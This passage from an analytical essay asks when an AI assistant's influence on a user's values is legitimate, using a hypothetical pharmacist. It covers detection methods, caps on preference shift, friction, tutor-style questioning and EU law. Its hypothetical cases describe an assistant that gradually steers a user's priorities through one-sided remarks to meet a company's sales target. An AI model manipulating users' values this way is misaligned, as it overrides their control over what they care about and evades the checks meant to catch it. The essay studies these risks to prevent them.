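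The criterion can also rule out changes for the better. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow secured legitimacy for everyone involved. Some people will find this too strict, but a rule that allowed such buttons whenever the result was good would leave the decision to whoever controlled them.

### What the criteria allow Lena

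In January, Lena would have rejected the ranking she holds in October, so a rule that protects her first ranking forbids even the balanced conversations in "argument". ParetoUD would probably forbid them too, because one of her possible selves would have preferred the life she would have had without the assistant. These are good reasons not to use either as a test of legitimacy. In January, Lena might also have said she wanted to hear good reasons and follow them. In that case, she could dislike the result without having a complaint about the process.

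In October, Lena approves of the result, but if her approval were enough to make the change legitimate, it would also excuse "optimised steering". Pettigrew's method could favour either ranking, depending on how much weight it gives to her values at different times.

Process-based accounts are clearer about "argument". Lena wasn't an aspirant, since she never set out to value promotion, but responding to good reasons is another way of taking part in a change. She didn't adapt like the fox either, because the choir and the senior post were both still available while she decided. Ammann's criterion allows the change as long as Lena could drop the subject, look for other views and change her mind back.

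"Request" is harder to judge because it depends on what Lena was asking for. If she wanted more ambition to earn more money, she was cultivating a trait for the sake of something she already valued, and the assistant should stop once she is ambitious enough to serve that purpose. But she may have sensed that running a department was worthwhile in a way she couldn't yet appreciate. In that case she was an aspirant, and she couldn't have said in January how much ambition would be enough.

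That doesn't entitle the assistant to decide for her. It could help her judge the value for herself by arranging for her to spend a day with the head of the department and then asking what she made of it. Nightly remarks about younger colleagues might make her just as ambitious, but she would do less of the judging herself. Her reason for asking also matters. If she wanted ambition only because the hospital had made rehearsals impossible, she might be planning her character sensibly, as the Stoic does, or she might just want to stop missing the choir.

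Suppose she says in June that she wants to slow down. On Lang's approach, the assistant could ask whether she is losing her nerve or has learned enough about ambition to know that she doesn't want more of it. Asking once might help her, but if it asked every evening until she agreed to carry on, she could no longer stop the change she had requested.

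## How the loss could be detected and prevented

By October, Lena judges the past ten months by standards she acquired during them, so her judgment is weak evidence of whether she has lost control over her values. Better evidence has to come from something the assistant couldn't change. She also needs to find out whether her values changed, whether the assistant changed them, and whether she could still change them back.

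### Evidence from outside the conversation

A dated record can show that a value changed, and roughly when. Suppose Lena writes in January that her family and her choir come before promotion, and that she wouldn't miss more than one rehearsal a month for work. The limit on rehearsals is more useful than the ranking because she can check it against the choir's attendance list in October.

Records can mislead because people's answers about their preferences depend on how they are asked. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people expressed different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. If Lena rates her priorities in January and chooses between two jobs in October, the change of question alone could explain a difference in her answers. Kanwal and Tran also hold that asking about a preference can shape it, so Lena might attend more rehearsals just because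 she had written down a limit. She would do best to answer the same questions each time and keep her answers where the assistant can't select from them.

Marta may notice changes that Lena wouldn't think to write down, such as no longer staying for a drink after rehearsal. But Marta has a reason to want Lena back in the choir, because she needs altos, and old friends sometimes mistake growth for corruption. A sister abroad and a former flatmate would be better witnesses if neither gained anything from Lena's return and each formed a view before hearing the other's. Even then, they could establish only that Lena had changed, and perhaps that the change seemed unlike her.

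Lena could also stop using the assistant for a month. In a well-known experiment of this kind, researchers paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Kanwal and Tran report that the users became less politically polarised and said they felt better. They also followed the news less, so it is hard to say whether the break freed them from an influence or just left them less informed.

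A month away from the assistant would be hard to interpret whatever happened. If Lena's ambition faded, she might only have needed encouragement, as a runner may stop when her running partner moves away, even though she still values running. If her ambition lasted, it might have done so because she had already paid for two courses, since people often persist with a failing plan because of what they have put into it.

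None of these methods shows what caused the change. To find out, researchers could randomly give the assistant to 1,000 pharmacists and withhold it from another 1,000, then compare their priorities after ten months. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that the assistant changes people's priorities, even if nobody had suspected its slant. Comparing users with people who chose not to use it would give much weaker evidence, because ambitious people may be more likely to sign up.

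However, an average can hide a large change in a few people. If the assistant raised the weight that 2 per cent of users give to promotion by 0.25 and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.005, which a trial of this size would probably miss. Lena also couldn't learn from the trial whether she was among the 2 per cent. If the pharmacists without the assistant worked alongside colleagues who had it, they might pick up some of the same ambition from them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

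The most direct way to distinguish "optimised steering" from "argument" is to learn what the company trained the assistant to do, since Lena might feel the same in both. But a sales target doesn't prove steering. In the calculation about her 300 conversations, a system that counted only the present conversation never steered. The training documents in "unaimed lean" might also contain nothing suspicious. Inspectors could learn more by training a second copy of the assistant on simulated users whose interests never change and comparing the two copies, which is the method Kasirzadeh and Evans use to identify user tampering. The test's reliability would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

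The best way to find out whether Lena can still revise her ambition is to see how she responds to a reason against it. Suppose her brother tells her that he has stopped ringing because she talks only about work. She might reconsider how much work should matter to her, or she might just schedule a weekly call. Scheduling the call would mean little by itself, because she may have thought about it and reasonably decided that a call is enough. It would be more worrying if she immediately accepted every point in favour of promotion but demanded overwhelming proof of anything against it.

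### Capping a system's influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences away from the course they would otherwise have taken. They call the rule by which a system chooses its actions a policy, written π. They compare it with a reference policy, π₀, which might be a different assistant or very little assistance at all. If θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, the gap between the two courses is

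Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]).

Here E means the average over the ways things might turn out under each policy, and *d* is some measure of the distance between the two averages. A policy is acceptable only if it meets both of these limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> at every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the total gap over the whole period, and δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

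Suppose Lena's preferences consist of a single number, the weight she gives to promotion, which starts at 0.30. After ten months, it would reach 0.35 with a reference assistant that has no sales target, but it reaches 0.55 with the company's assistant. If the weight rises steadily in both cases, the gap grows by 0.02 a month and ends at 0.20. With *B* set at 0.60 and δ<sub>max</sub> at 0.15, this course can be compared with three others.

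| How the gap develops over ten months | Largest gap | Total of the monthly gaps | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.02 a month | 0.20 | 1.10 | No |
| Grows by 0.01 a month | 0.10 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Jumps to 0.05 in the first month and stays there | 0.05 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Stays at zero, then jumps to 0.15 in month 8 and stays there | 0.15 | 0.45 | Yes |

The limits stop the steering, but they also allow some odd results. δ<sub>max</sub> limits the size of the gap, however quickly it appears, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. It therefore allows the jump in month 8, even though the jump happens all at once. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one month to the next. The budget also counts a lasting gap again every month, so an early change uses more of it than a late one, and a system could stay within budget by steering near the end.

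Comparing averages creates another loophole. If an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower Lena's weight by 0.20 relative to the reference, the average gap would be zero. Designers could avoid this by comparing the whole spread of outcomes. But nobody can observe Lena both with and without the assistant, so they would have to estimate the gap from groups of users, which has the usual weaknesses of group comparisons.

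The result depends heavily on who chooses the reference. If the company chose last year's version of its own assistant, and both versions had the same slant, "unaimed lean" would show almost no gap. If a regulator chose a life without any assistant, every effect would count, including the effects of good advice. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison varies with the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also concede that a reference without intervention is a poor guide when a person's present course is harmful, as with addiction. A large change from that course may be what helps an addicted person.

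The cap restricts good and bad changes alike because it measures only their distance, not their direction. If fair arguments raised Lena's weight on promotion to 0.55 in "argument", the change would exceed the same limits as the steering did. The change she asked for in "request" might exceed them too. Exempting changes that the person endorses may not solve this, because a thorough influence can also produce the endorsement.

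Kanwal and Tran pair the cap with other conditions that, unlike the cap, concern how a system influences people. For example, a system should not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them. This would count against an assistant that told Lena only the advantages of the senior post. A system should also preserve a person's options when it is unsure what she wants. These conditions seem closer to what matters than distance does. A cap might still be useful as an alarm that prompts someone to check how an unusually large shift happened. Kanwal and Tran only sketch their proposal, with no experiment and no figures for the limits, so it is too early to say how well a cap would work as a limit or as an alarm.

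### Friction and questions

Buijsman and colleagues suggest that designers add "positive friction", small obstacles that interrupt easy use and prompt people to reflect. Lena's assistant might, for instance, ask her to name her own priorities before it suggests a rota. This is meant to make her more aware of what she wants and why, which would help her judge whether a change fits her practical identity. They acknowledge that the idea needs more testing.

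Some evidence comes from a different kind of decision. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forms of friction, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People who faced this friction accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who only received an explanation with each one. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for any company that competes for users.

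The meal experiment had better and worse answers, but a question about values can steer someone without containing any error. "Which of your career goals did you advance this week?" and "What would you be sorry to lose?" both prompt Lena to reflect, but on different parts of her life. She may also start dismissing a question without reading it if one appears every evening.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend combining friction with systems that adapt to each user's values, partly because examining every small shift would be exhausting. Adaptation could help someone whose culture the default assistant represents poorly. It would help Lena less, because an assistant that adapted to her in October would be adapting to the ambition it had already encouraged.

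Koralus wants assistants to behave more like philosophy tutors. A good tutor introduces the main questions about a subject and makes sure the student's view can withstand them, but doesn't try to win the student over, and the two may end up disagreeing. For Koralus, a change of mind prompted by someone else's question can still be a person's own, provided the question helps her towards what he calls erotetic equilibrium. A judgement is in this state when it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of further questions she considered.

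Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. If he thought about it longer, he would probably choose the same thing. Then the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and he orders that for fear of missing out. The app's question has led him to a choice he wouldn't have stuck with on reflection. Koralus therefore requires the assistant to aim to help its user reach stable judgements, and not just to phrase its advice as questions.

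This is a good description of what goes wrong in "optimised steering". A remark about a younger colleague's promotion may influence Lena only until someone asks why the colleague's age should matter to her. Koralus also expects people only to respond to relevant questions when they arise, not to question everything, so a tutor-like assistant could let most rotas pass without comment.

It is hard to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus would take them from communities of people who seek the truth about a subject, and each user would choose which communities to join. But after ten months, Lena might well choose a community of ambitious pharmacists, which might have twenty good questions about careers and none about choirs. And if the steering had changed her values thoroughly enough, her judgements could be in perfect equilibrium.

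Koralus reports no trial of such an assistant, and the closest evidence is mixed. Giving the Turkish students hints instead of answers protected their learning. But the models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment temporarily shifted people's priorities even without recommending anything, so an assistant that avoids recommendations may protect a person's skills better than it protects her values.

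### What the law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act already bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

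The ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour even if nobody meant it to. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. This makes it easier to apply the ban to "optimised steering", where nobody at the company chose the remarks. It is harder to apply the ban to "unaimed lean", because a constant slant is hardly a purposeful technique.

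A ban tied to distorted decisions is also poorly suited to slow value change. By October, Lena may apply for the senior post with full information about it and a clear head. She would not have applied in January, but it is hard to identify a decision she could not make in an informed way. The steering slightly impaired many small decisions, but it mostly changed the standard she uses to make the rest.

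The harm requirement is a further obstacle, because the Act's recitals mainly concern serious effects on people's health or finances. Under the guidelines, authorities should also consider cumulative effects, how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible, so gradual influence is not excluded. The ban might apply if Lena ran up debts on courses or became ill from overwork. But if she were promoted and earned more, she would probably have suffered no significant harm in the Act's sense, even if she had little control left over her values.

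Two newer proposals focus more on design. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also apply to some general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time. The same question applies to changes in a person's values. The Act would not protect Lena, because she is an adult.

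The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect consumers of all ages. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. This wording does not require significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company that manipulated Lena into talking to its assistant every night could therefore break the law even if she bought nothing.

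But the proposal concerns people as consumers. It might well cover steering that led Lena to buy courses, but it might not cover steering that led her to give up rehearsals or take extra shifts, because those are not purchases. If a charity ran an assistant with the same slant and sold nothing, a consumer law might not apply at all.

The proposal also covers addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this draft and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Users would be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling, and Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* reports that the rules would also apply to chatbots that encourage people to keep talking. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament quoted in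 The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objects that a hidden off switch leaves the responsibility with users. Her objection is especially strong when the influence is on values, because people who are pleased with how they have changed have little reason to look for the switch.

At the end of 2026 the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text, which could change a good deal. Under the draft, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

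### Proposed rights

Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated in *Manipulation* (2025). He treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He thinks a general legal right would risk being vague and too broad, so lawmakers should start by banning particular practices, especially ones that amount to taking people's money or time. This approach is sensible for hidden fees but helps Lena less. No single remark in "optimised steering" looks like a practice anyone would ban, and in "unaimed lean" there may be nobody tricking her.

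A right to mental integrity could go further and cover a change of values directly, without first requiring proof of a bad decision or a financial loss. Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg described it in 2021 as the counterpart of the right to bodily integrity, which protects people from significant interference with their bodies without their consent. One argument for it is consistency. If a surgeon may not alter someone's knee without permission, it seems odd that a company may alter what that person cares about.

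The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for a person's "physical and mental integrity", but it is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law. Extending the right to companies would require lawmakers to decide what counts as interference, because people routinely change each other's minds without the permission they would usually need to touch a stranger's body. A right that covered every unrequested influence would forbid the assistant in "argument" from mentioning the rehearsals Lena would miss. A right that covered only influence that doesn't work through reasons would allow that remark and prohibit some of the steering, but a court would have to decide whether twenty true but one-sided remarks had worked through reasons.

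A court would also have to decide how far Lena's consent extended in "request". In "optimised steering", it would have to disregard the approval she gave afterwards, because otherwise the right would protect her least from the most effective influence.

Lena is also unlikely to sue over a change she welcomes. The Digital Fairness Act would partly avoid this problem by letting the Commission itself investigate widespread infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Its inspectors could then examine how the company trained the assistant without waiting for her to complain.
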